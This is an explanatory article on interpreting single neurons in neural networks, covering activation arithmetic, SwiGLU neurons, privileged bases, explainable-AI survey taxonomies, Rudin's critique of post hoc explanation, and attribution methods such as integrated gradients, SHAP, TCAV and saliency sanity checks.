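# Interpreting individual neurons in neural networks

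## What a neuron's activation is, and what interpreting it means

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of small units called neurons. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines how these units respond by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are right, so the finished network can work very well without its makers knowing how. Interpreting individual neurons is one way of finding out. Researchers pick a single neuron, examine which inputs raise its output and how that output affects later parts of the network, and try to describe what they find in words. They might conclude that a neuron responds to crosswalks, or that it makes the name John a more likely output. The practice developed around image networks and is now part of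 mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks. Researchers still dispute whether single neurons are the right thing to describe in a large language model. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, were on opposite sides in late 2026.

### The arithmetic of one neuron

A neuron takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

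a = φ(w·x + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b the constant (the bias), φ the activation function, and a the neuron's activation. For example, a neuron might have weights (2, −1, 0.5), a bias of −1, and the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as its activation function. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. On the input (1, 0.5, 1), the sum is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.0, so the activation is 1.0. On (0, 1, 1), the sum is 0 − 1 + 0.5 − 1 = −1.5, which ReLU turns into 0. Researchers would say that the neuron fires on the first input but not on the second, where "fires" loosely means that the activation is well away from zero.

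The weights act as a template. The better an input matches them, the larger the weighted sum, and the bias sets how good the match must be for the neuron to activate. An activation's size means little by itself. If you double a ReLU neuron's weights and bias, and halve the weights that later units apply to its activation, the network's outputs stay the same but the neuron's activations all double. An activation is therefore high or low only relative to the same neuron's activations on other inputs.

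### Neurons in image networks and language models

A convolutional network, the standard design for images through most of the 2010s, slides one small set of weights across the picture and applies the formula at every position, producing a grid of activations called the activation map. For example, sliding the weights (−1, 1), with no bias, along a row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 gives the sums 0, 1, 0, −1, which ReLU turns into 0, 1, 0, 0. The only nonzero activation is at the step from dark to light. In a convolutional network, one neuron means one channel, which is the set of weights together with its map. Researchers take the map's maximum or average when they need one number per image.

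Many image networks end in dense layers, where each neuron takes input from the whole previous layer and outputs one number per image, its activation. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) studied a dense layer of 64 neurons in a network that sorted photographs into ten kinds of scene. Neuron 1's highest activation over 1,370 photographs was 10.90, and their method produced the candidate label "cross_walk" for that neuron.

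A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds to it through an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token's vector separately. The neurons are the hidden units of the MLP block, so they are not part of the residual stream itself.

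Older transformers use the ReLU formula above, or a smoother relative of it, for several thousand neurons at once. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out replacements in which each neuron multiplies two quantities. The variant that caught on, SwiGLU, gives a neuron the activation

a = Swish(g·x) × (v·x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector g produces the gate input g·x, and v produces a second projection, v·x, of the same input. Swish is a softened ReLU. It leaves large positive values almost unchanged and takes large negative values close to zero, with a dip to about −0.28 in between. If g·x is 2 and v·x is −0.5, Swish(2) is about 1.76 and the activation is about 1.76 × −0.5 = −0.88. If v·x were +0.5 instead, the activation would be +0.88. If g·x is −4, the gate is nearly closed. Swish(−4) is about −0.07, so either value of v·x gives an activation of less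 than 0.04 in size.

A SwiGLU neuron's activation can be positive or negative, whereas a ReLU neuron's is never negative. Each sign is called a pole, and the two poles may respond to quite different texts. Shazeer had no theory of why the GLU variants improved the model and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons as poorly understood. It lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that use SwiGLU, so neurons in current open models normally have two poles to interpret.

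Once a neuron's activation is computed, the neuron adds a vector to the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of an MLP block as a sum over its neurons, in which each activation multiplies that neuron's output vector, which is fixed by training. In a toy residual stream of three numbers, a neuron with output vector (0.3, 0, −0.2) and activation −0.88 adds (−0.26, 0, 0.18). The input determines how much of the output vector the neuron adds and with which sign, but not the line along which the vector lies. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream by hand to shift what a model does.

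The sign of the activation is an accident of training. Negating both v and the output vector would swap positive and negative activations but leave the block's output unchanged, so a positive activation does not imply approval, presence or importance.

### What "this neuron means X" can claim

Saying that a neuron means X can be a claim about what makes it fire, what effect it has, or what role it plays. The first claim is that X in the input is what drives the activation away from zero. The second is that the neuron pushes the model's output toward X when it fires. The third is that the neuron does job X within some computation, which covers both what drives it and what later parts of the network do with the result. People conflate these claims, but evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

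Dalal and colleagues tested whether the label "crosswalk" predicts when neuron 1 fires. They searched Google for the label to find new images, and 165 of the 186 they used drove the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum activation. This is decent evidence that the label describes which images activate the neuron, but it doesn't show what the network does with the activation. The activation might determine whether the network classifies a photograph as "street", or it might have almost no effect on the output.

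A neuron's direct effect on a transformer's output is relatively easy to calculate because the model's last step is nearly linear. That step multiplies the final residual stream by a vector for each token in the vocabulary to get a score for each possible next token. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a neuron's direct contribution to the score of "John" is its activation times the dot product of its output vector with the vector for "John". If that dot product were −3, an activation of −0.88 would add 2.64 to the score. The neuron can also affect the score indirectly, through later layers that use what it added to the residual stream, and this calculation doesn't include those effects.

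*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a real neuron of this kind. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. It does this when its activation is negative, which subtracts its output vector. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention John. Password cracking and the Gospels seem unrelated, but the neuron has the same simple effect in both contexts.

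Claims about a neuron's role take more work to support. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trace how earlier neurons drive a given neuron and how later ones use its output. They focus mainly on the resulting computational function and treat similarity among the activating texts as secondary. They argue that whether a set of texts looks like one concept or several depends on what the observer counts as a concept, and that texts that seem unrelated at first may share something that shows up only once the computation is clear. The argument is fair, but a sufficiently abstract role can be found for almost any jumble of inputs, so a proposed role needs a test that could prove it wrong.

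### A neuron in general and one activation

Explaining what a neuron responds to in general is different from explaining why it fired on a particular input. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) places explanations of networks on a scale from local, concerning a single input, to global, concerning the whole network, and the same scale works for one neuron. A complete global explanation of the ReLU neuron above is that it fires whenever 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ is greater than 1. A local explanation of its activation on (1, 0.5, 1) is that the first number contributed 2, the second −0.5, the third 0.5 and the bias −1, so it fired because of the first number. That explanation is correct for this input but doesn't describe the neuron in general, because the neuron also fires on (0, 0, 3), at 0.5, where the first number contributes nothing.

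Using a neuron's label to explain a single activation is just as risky, because a label can be right about most of the images it names and still be a bad guess about why the neuron fired on a particular image. Besides the crosswalk images, Dalal and colleagues showed their network images fetched under the other neurons' labels, and 28.9% of those also drove neuron 1 past the 80% mark. If 50 of 1,000 photographs showed a crosswalk, then at the measured rates about 44 of the 50 would activate the neuron strongly, and so would about 275 of the other 950. Only 14% of the strong activations would then come from crosswalk photographs. The real figure may be higher, since some images fetched under words like "road" presumably had crosswalks in them.

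### Why single neurons might carry meaning at all

A layer of 2,000 neurons produces 2,000 numbers, which together mark a point in a 2,000-dimensional space where each neuron is one axis. A concept could in principle lie along any direction in that space, and most directions combine many axes. We therefore need a reason to expect the axes themselves, called the neuron basis, to be worth interpreting.

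In a purely linear network, there would be no reason to interpret individual neurons. Ferrando and colleagues show this with a network that multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and then by W₂. If we insert a rotation after W₁ and the reverse rotation before W₂, the two cancel and the output stays the same for every input, but each hidden unit now holds a different mixture of the old ones. Since any rotated set of axes works equally well, the particular set a researcher interprets is arbitrary.

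When an activation function is applied to each unit separately, a rotation before it and the inverse rotation after it no longer cancel. For example, if two hidden units have sums (1, −1), ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ because ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the rotation removed the negative value. The same holds for SwiGLU, which multiplies its two projections unit by unit.

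In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. They argue that channels in convolutional networks and neurons in transformer MLP blocks have one, but the residual stream does not. A privileged basis gives some reason to expect training to align concepts with individual axes, though it does not guarantee it. A threshold acts on one axis at a time, so if a concept has its own axis, the threshold can cut off weak, accidental matches without affecting other concepts. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. They add that neurons that respond to a single concept seem rare in large language models, where many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

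The residual stream is a less clear-cut case than the argument predicts. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) recorded residual-stream values from 12 language models on 627 sentences. They matched each coordinate of one model with the most correlated coordinate of another, then repeated the matching after randomly rotating the axes. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation should have made no difference. The average correlation on held-out sentences fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs of models. The gap was close to zero in untrained networks and grew during training. The best rotation they could find produced much better matches than the native axes, so most of the shared structure lies along other directions.

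Their result concerns coordinates with no activation function of their own. The case for interpreting MLP neurons individually is stronger, since their axes are privileged by construction. But de Varda and colleagues also point out that a privileged axis can respond to several things. To be privileged, it only has to carry more of the relevant information than a random direction would.

### Where the hope came from

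The idea that one cell could stand for one thing is older than deep learning. In a 1969 lecture at MIT, the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin described a fictional surgeon who removed the brain cells that encoded a patient's mother and then moved on to "grandmother cells". *The Value of Failure in Science* recounts that Lettvin meant to mock the idea, but the term spread anyway. Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something similar in the same decade. Much later, electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients recorded a cell that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Even this famous cell did not match one person exactly. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that it did not respond to Aniston standing next to Brad Pitt, but did respond to her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

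Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) cited grandmother cells as the inspiration for *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, the paper remembered for its "cat neuron". They trained a network with a billion connections on unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then checked how well each neuron, with a suitable threshold, separated faces from other images. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 74% for the best of 100,000 simple linear filters and 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. When the researchers removed images with detectable faces from the training data, the best neuron's score fell to 72.5%, which suggests that the network had learned its face detector from the faces in the videos. The best neuron for cat faces reached 74.8%, ten points above guessing, so it responded preferentially to cats but far from exclusively.

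The sentiment neuron is a much clearer example. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, a predecessor of the transformer, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. A classifier that compared the value of just one of the network's 4,096 units with a threshold sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. They also tested the unit's effect by fixing its value at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. The reviews were usually positive or negative to match, but one generated with the unit at −1 began "Great little item."

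## How surveys of explainable AI frame the black-box problem

Radford and colleagues had every weight of their network, but they couldn't tell from the weights that one of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment. They had to run reviews through the network and watch its units to find out. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people, call such a model a black box. Surveys of the field classify the methods for explaining these models. Early surveys gave single neurons very little space, while later ones treated them as a separate topic.

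### What makes a model a black box

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) writes that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Her main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Publishing the formula for COMPAS would end the secrecy, but a language model whose weights anyone can download is still a black box because the network is just as complicated.

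*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) calls a model a black box when people cannot understand the reasoning behind it and its output gives no clue to that reasoning. A model can be a black box even when people can read its weights. The example neuron fires whenever 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ is greater than 1. If the three inputs are a loan applicant's income, debts and savings, that rule is an explanation. If they are the activations of three other neurons, the rule doesn't explain anything until someone knows what those neurons respond to, which raises the same problem for each of them in the layer below. Real networks can also have many more parameters than this example, such as the 62 million in AlexNet, an image network from 2012.

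Whether size alone can make a model a black box depends on how interpretability is defined. Zhang and colleagues define it as the ability to give explanations in terms a human understands, ideally terms from the model's subject area. By that definition, the Linux source code is interpretable, even though it is overwhelming, and so is a very deep decision tree. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a stricter standard, by which a person must be able to work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time. A deep enough decision tree fails that standard and can be less transparent than a small neural network. Naming neurons helps a network meet Zhang and colleagues' definition, because it attaches understandable terms to intermediate quantities in the computation. It does little to meet the standard Lipton describes, since nobody could keep the names of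 several hundred thousand neurons in mind at once.

In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) present the black-box problem as a puzzle. Engineers know a language model's hardware, its matrix multiplications and its training objective, but they can't predict many of its abilities from these facts.

### Three ways to sort explanations

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) sets out three distinctions that recur in the literature. The first is between models that are interpretable by design and models that are explained afterwards, or post hoc. Rudin's example of the first kind is a list of three if-then rules that uses only a defendant's age and number of past crimes to predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. The rules are the whole model, so they need no separate explanation. Trepan, a 1996 method that Guidotti and colleagues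 describe, explains a trained neural network post hoc. It feeds the network many inputs, records the answers, and grows a decision tree that gives the same answers as often as possible. The rate of agreement is called the tree's fidelity. Fidelity differs from accuracy because copying the network's mistakes also raises fidelity.

The second distinction is between global and local explanations. Trepan's tree is global because it describes the network's behavior on all inputs. LIME gives local explanations by fitting a simple model to a black box's outputs on variations of a single input. It can reveal, for instance, that a classifier labeled one animal a wolf because there was snow in the background.

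Trepan and LIME are model-agnostic because they need only a model's outputs, so they would work on any kind of model. Class activation mapping, which highlights the regions of an image that led to a classification, is model-specific because it uses activations from late in a convolutional network and has no equivalent for models such as decision trees.

A neuron label is a post hoc, model-specific explanation. It describes how one neuron among thousands behaves across all inputs, so it is neither a global explanation of the model nor a local explanation of a single output. For example, knowing exactly what neuron 1 in Dalal and colleagues' scene classifier responds to would not be enough to explain the classifier or any one of its classifications.

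### From a minor category to a subject of its own

Guidotti and colleagues organized their 2018 survey around four problems: explaining a whole model, explaining one outcome, inspecting how a model works inside, and designing a transparent model. They placed work on neurons under inspection. Of the more than 50 methods in the survey's main list, only three had "neurons activation" as their type of explanation. One was a tool for watching an image network's activations live, another was a study of how information changes across layers during training, and the third was the work on the sentiment neuron. Most of the other methods explained predictions made from tabular data. Guidotti and colleagues found no agreement on what an explanation is, and no serious attempt to measure how well people understand one.

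Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018) sorted the reasons for wanting an explanation: to justify a decision, to keep control of a system, to improve it, or to discover something from it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), covered about 400 papers and defined explainability relative to an audience. For example, a researcher debugging a network might learn a lot from a neuron's label, but an applicant whom the network has refused a loan would learn almost nothing from it.

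Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also adopted three levels of transparency from Lipton. A person can work through a simulatable model in full. In a decomposable model, each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. Algorithmic transparency, the weakest level, requires only that mathematical analysis can show how the model gets from input to output. Labeling neurons is an attempt to make a network decomposable. But Barredo Arrieta and colleagues require every part to be understandable without additional tools, and a label that came from running thousands of photographs through the network doesn't meet that requirement. A fully labeled network would therefore still count as a black box with post hoc explanations. They also list measuring explanations as an open problem, and it is particularly hard for neurons. Researchers can count how many parameters a simplified model saves, but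 they have no comparable number for how much a picture or a sentence adds to someone's understanding.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues published the first of these surveys to make neuron meanings a major category, which they called "hidden semantics". They ranked four types of explanation from least to most explanatory: examples of similar inputs, attribution (scores for how much each part of the input contributed), hidden semantics, and logical rules. They reasoned that a rule is complete as it stands, whereas a heat map over a photograph explains something only once a person works out what the highlighted region shows. Hidden semantics explain only part of the network, and most of the work at the time was on images.

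Several cells of their classification were empty, including the one for methods designed to explain why a hidden neuron fired on a particular input, though they noted that researchers could adapt attribution methods for this. They also knew of no good measure for evaluating pictures of what a neuron responds to, and they warned that networks do not necessarily learn representations people can interpret. One response is to intervene during training. They described a method that adds a penalty to push each late channel of an image network toward a single object part, such as an animal's head, and they considered this kind of intervention underexplored.

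Two surveys from 2022 cover only network internals. *Toward Transparent AI*, by Räuker and colleagues, sorts methods by whether they explain weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, by Sajjad and colleagues, is entirely about neurons in networks that process language.

### What language models changed

By 2025 researchers were using one language model to write free-text descriptions of the parts of another. Earlier methods checked neurons against a fixed list of concepts and could miss anything not on the list. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the newer work and divides the parts being described into components and abstractions. Components are native parts of the model, such as neurons and the attention heads that move information between tokens. Abstractions are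 units that researchers construct or trace. They include circuits, which are groups of parts that carry out a task together, and the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sparse sum of learned directions.

The neuron is the smallest component in this scheme. Feldhus and Kopf doubt that it is a good unit of analysis because so many neurons are polysemantic. They report that this problem led researchers to use sparse autoencoders, but they don't consider it solved, and they cite results in which simple linear classifiers outperformed sparse autoencoders.

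The survey defines a neuron as one hidden dimension of the MLP block and counts it as having fired if its activation is positive. That works for ReLU, but the survey also includes work on Llama 3.1, whose SwiGLU neurons can affect the output when their activation is either positive or negative. For example, neuron 2760 promotes "John" when its activation is negative, but the definition counts it as not firing.

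Feldhus and Kopf's main complaint is that most automatic scores measure whether a description matches a neuron's activations, while few measure whether it correctly predicts the neuron's effect on the output. They call for more tests that intervene on the model, a benchmark of components with agreed descriptions, and studies of the models that write the descriptions, which may be biased toward simple concepts such as city names over abstract ones such as grammatical relations. Automatically describing arbitrary circuits also remains an open problem.

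Keller and Eisenmann use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued that a full account of an information-processing system must cover the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out that procedure. They put neuron analysis at the physical level and circuit analysis at the procedural level. The fit is loose, because a neuron in a network is a step in a calculation, and elsewhere in the chapter they treat computer chips as the physical substrate. Still, the placement shows that they rank single neurons low as an explanation of what a model does.

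Both surveys cite a 2023 OpenAI project in which GPT-4 wrote descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 descriptions, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 for predicting the neuron's activations, where 1 is a perfect match. Keller and Eisenmann attribute this partly to neurons that match no human concept and to neurons that respond to several. A low score doesn't prove that a neuron is of either kind, because GPT-4 may have missed the pattern. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that current methods explain only a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons.

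### One word for several aims

Lipton complained in 2016 that papers called models interpretable without specifying what they meant or what purpose interpretability served. He found that people wanted interpretability for different reasons, including trust, causal knowledge, good performance in new conditions, useful information and fair decisions. An interpretation can serve one of these aims and fail another. Lipton's example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, so finding it in the model would teach people something true about the data. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would withdraw the treatment that had made the prediction correct.

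Neuron labels have the same weakness. A curious researcher can learn from the label "crosswalk" which photographs activate neuron 1. A developer who wants to use the network in a country with differently painted crosswalks would have to test it on photographs from there. An auditor who wants to know whether the network relies on crosswalks to recognize streets would have to change the neuron's activation and see whether the classification changes. Neither can tell from the word "interpretable" whether anyone has run the test they need.

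### Rudin's case against explaining afterwards

Rudin argues that people should stop explaining black boxes after the fact when the stakes are high. She treats an explanation as a second model that imitates the original. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, so if the original is still needed, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are.

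Even if a simple model closely matches a black box's outputs, the two may compute them differently. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race among its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS was racially biased. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the scores could depend on race only through those two factors. She also argues that explanations can have too little detail to be meaningful. In one of her examples, a map meant to show which parts of an image a network uses is nearly the same for the answers "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

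Much of this also applies to neuron labels, because a label is in effect a very small model of a neuron. Only a neuron's formula, together with the formulas of everything that feeds into it, describes the neuron completely faithfully, so any short phrase leaves something out. Labels can also have the same problem as models of COMPAS. A neuron that responded to parallel white stripes would do well in a test on crosswalk photographs, but the label "crosswalk" would name something that merely tends to occur with the stripes. Unlike ProPublica, which had no access to COMPAS's formula, researchers who study a neuron can trace its inputs, change its activation and observe the effect, so they can test a claim about mechanism directly.

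Defenders of post hoc explanation mostly concede that it is imperfect but argue that it is still useful. Lipton points out that people explain their own decisions after the fact, although nobody can follow the workings of their brains, and that a diagnostic model can help a doctor by pointing to similar cases without revealing how it works. Zhang and colleagues note that post hoc methods apply to most existing networks, whereas building interpretability in means changing the architecture or the training. Keller and Eisenmann consider the case for smaller, more interpretable models significant, but call mechanistic interpretability indispensable for understanding language models.

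For language models, the defenders have the stronger argument. Rudin's evidence that simple models match complex ones comes from problems like predicting rearrest, credit risk and power-grid failures, where the inputs are already meaningful quantities. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks designers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. No list of rules can hold a conversation or write a program, so people who want to understand a system that does these things have to study the black box.

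That is a reason to attempt explanations, but it doesn't make any of them more accurate. Rudin suggests calling approximations of a model "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and similar care would help with neuron labels. "Crosswalk detector" is a poor summary of neuron 1, because many images fetched under other labels also activated it in Dalal and colleagues' tests. It is more accurate to say that the neuron fires strongly on most crosswalk images and on many others.

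## Choosing between a neuron-level and a coarser explanation

Suppose a researcher suspects that a classifier labeled an animal a wolf because of snow in the background. The researcher can check this by painting over the snow and running the picture again, without examining individual neurons. Several popular methods work at this coarser level, either by scoring parts of an input or by looking for a concept in a whole layer. They usually take less effort than studying neurons one at a time, and they are the better choice for many questions. But researchers have found that some of them can't answer the questions people most often use them for.

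### Scoring the parts of an input

Feature attribution scores how much each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to one output. The simplest version, gradient saliency, takes a trained network, one image and one class, and computes how fast the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The result is a heat map showing which pixels the score is most sensitive to.

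Grad-CAM estimates which regions of the image supported the class, using the last convolutional layer. For each channel, it averages the gradient of the class score over the activation map and multiplies the map by that average. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, which gives a blurry heat map. Each channel is a neuron, so Grad-CAM uses neurons, but because it sums their maps, the heat map doesn't show which neurons were active in a given region.

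A gradient can be zero even when the input matters a great deal. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, describe a small network whose output is 2x up to a ceiling of 1. At x = 1 the output is stuck at the ceiling, so a slight change in x has no effect, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the real input x:

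IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 2 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so x gets a score of 1, which is the whole output. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for x and the baseline, a property called completeness. Each pixel's score measures how much of that difference the pixel accounts for.

LIME creates its variations on an input by switching random words or image regions off. The simple model it fits to the outputs is linear, and the variations closest to the original count most. LIME returns one weight per word or region. SHAP also needs only the model's outputs. It estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have their real values and all others have baseline values.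 With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i switches from its baseline value to its real one. The first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S switch before i does. A Shapley value is therefore feature i's average effect over every order in which the features could switch. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values are complete. Two features require four runs of the model and twenty require more than a million, so SHAP usually works from a sample of the sets.

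### Looking for a concept in a layer

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a review is positive. Training yields an accuracy and a direction in the layer along which the property varies. High accuracy means that a linear rule can predict the property from the layer, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information. Radford and colleagues trained a probe on all the units of their network, and its accuracy alone would not have revealed that a single unit held nearly all the sentiment information the probe could extract.

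Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) asks whether the output is sensitive to such a direction. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the researcher picks a concept, such as "striped", and collects photos of striped objects along with random photos. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector, v. The TCAV score for class k is the fraction of that class's inputs for which a small step along v raises the class score:

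TCAV = (number of class-k inputs x with ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v > 0) / (number of class-k inputs)

Here f(x) is the layer's activations and hₖ is the rest of the network, which turns them into the score for class k. If a step toward "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra photos, the TCAV score is 0.9. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing whether the concept "woman" matters to a network's score for "doctor", which no map of individual pixels would reveal. The TCAV score uses only the sign of each effect, so a tiny positive effect counts as much as a large one, and it covers only concepts that someone thought to test.

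### Two networks that compute exclusive-or

The exclusive-or function outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Here are two networks that compute it with two ReLU neurons each.

Network A: h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = h1 − 2h2

Network B: h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = h1 + h2

| Input (x1, x2) | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: y | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: y |
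|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we want to explain the output at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline. The Shapley formula uses the outputs for all four inputs, which are 0 with neither feature on, 1 with only one on, and 0 with both on. Switching x1 on first raises the output by 1, and switching it on second lowers the output by 1. Its Shapley value is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, and the value for x2 is the same. Both networks give these values. Any method that only runs them on inputs of 0 and 1 must give the same explanation for both, because their outputs on those inputs never differ.

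The two networks differ in what their neurons compute. In A, h1 counts how many inputs are on, and h2 fires only when both are. At (1, 1), h1 adds 2 to the output and h2 subtracts 2, so the output is zero. In B, each neuron fires when its own input is on without the other, so neither fires at (1, 1). We can use this to predict what happens when a neuron fails. If h2 is stuck at zero, A outputs 2 instead of 0 at (1, 1) but is right at the other three corners, whereas B is still right at (1, 1) but fails at (0, 1). We can also predict from the formulas that the networks disagree between the corners. At (0.5, 0.5), for example, A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

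Some coarser methods can also detect a difference if they have access to the network's internals. A linear probe for "both inputs are 1" works perfectly on A's hidden layer, but no probe can work on B's because (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce identical activations there. TCAV is less dependable. In A, a classifier can identify the case where both inputs are 1 by checking either that h2 is above 0.5 or that h1 is above 1.5. Since y = h1 − 2h2, a step along h2 lowers the output and a step along h1 raises it. These two perfect classifiers would therefore give TCAV scores of 0 and 1 for the same concept and class. A real layer has thousands of dimensions and many more ways to separate two sets of photos, so it is worth retraining the classifier several times before trusting a score.

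The neuron-level explanation has drawbacks even in this example. It needs two descriptions per network plus an account of how the output combines them, and nothing learned about A's neurons applies to B. The coarser explanation, "the output is 1 when the inputs differ", is shorter and true of both. Someone who only wants to know whether switching x1 off would change the output at (1, 1) can find out by running the network once more. These neurons also have tidy descriptions, but GPT-4 found good ones for very few of the neurons in GPT-2 XL.

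### Maps that hardly depend on the network

A convincing heat map, such as one that highlights the bird in a photograph, might look the same even if the network had learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. This network has learned nothing about how images relate to their correct labels, so a map that explains that relationship should differ from the original network's map.

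Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU. Both it and its combination with Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps no matter how much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomized. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained network, and could not have helped anyone debug the model.

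Randomizing the network's weights scrambled the signs of the integrated gradients scores, but a viewer could still make out the bird. This is partly because the formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, the black background of a handwritten digit always scores zero, so the digit shows up whatever the network has learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out that multiplication and found that every method that didn't alter the gradients during backpropagation responded to randomized weights.

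*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the original tasks may have confounded the tests, because when a picture contains one object, a reasonable map and a meaningless one may both outline it. The study instead used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation also passed these tests, with maps that highlighted the relevant object and differed from those of a random network. Its poor record therefore depends partly on the pictures in the test, although the study accepts that an explanation which ignores the model is useless for debugging it.

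Researchers still use these tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied weight randomization to a newer kind of image network, found little similarity between the maps from before and after randomization, and concluded that the maps show which parts of an image the model really uses. That conclusion is too strong, because passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights, and such a map can still highlight the wrong region.

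### What an attribution score leaves open

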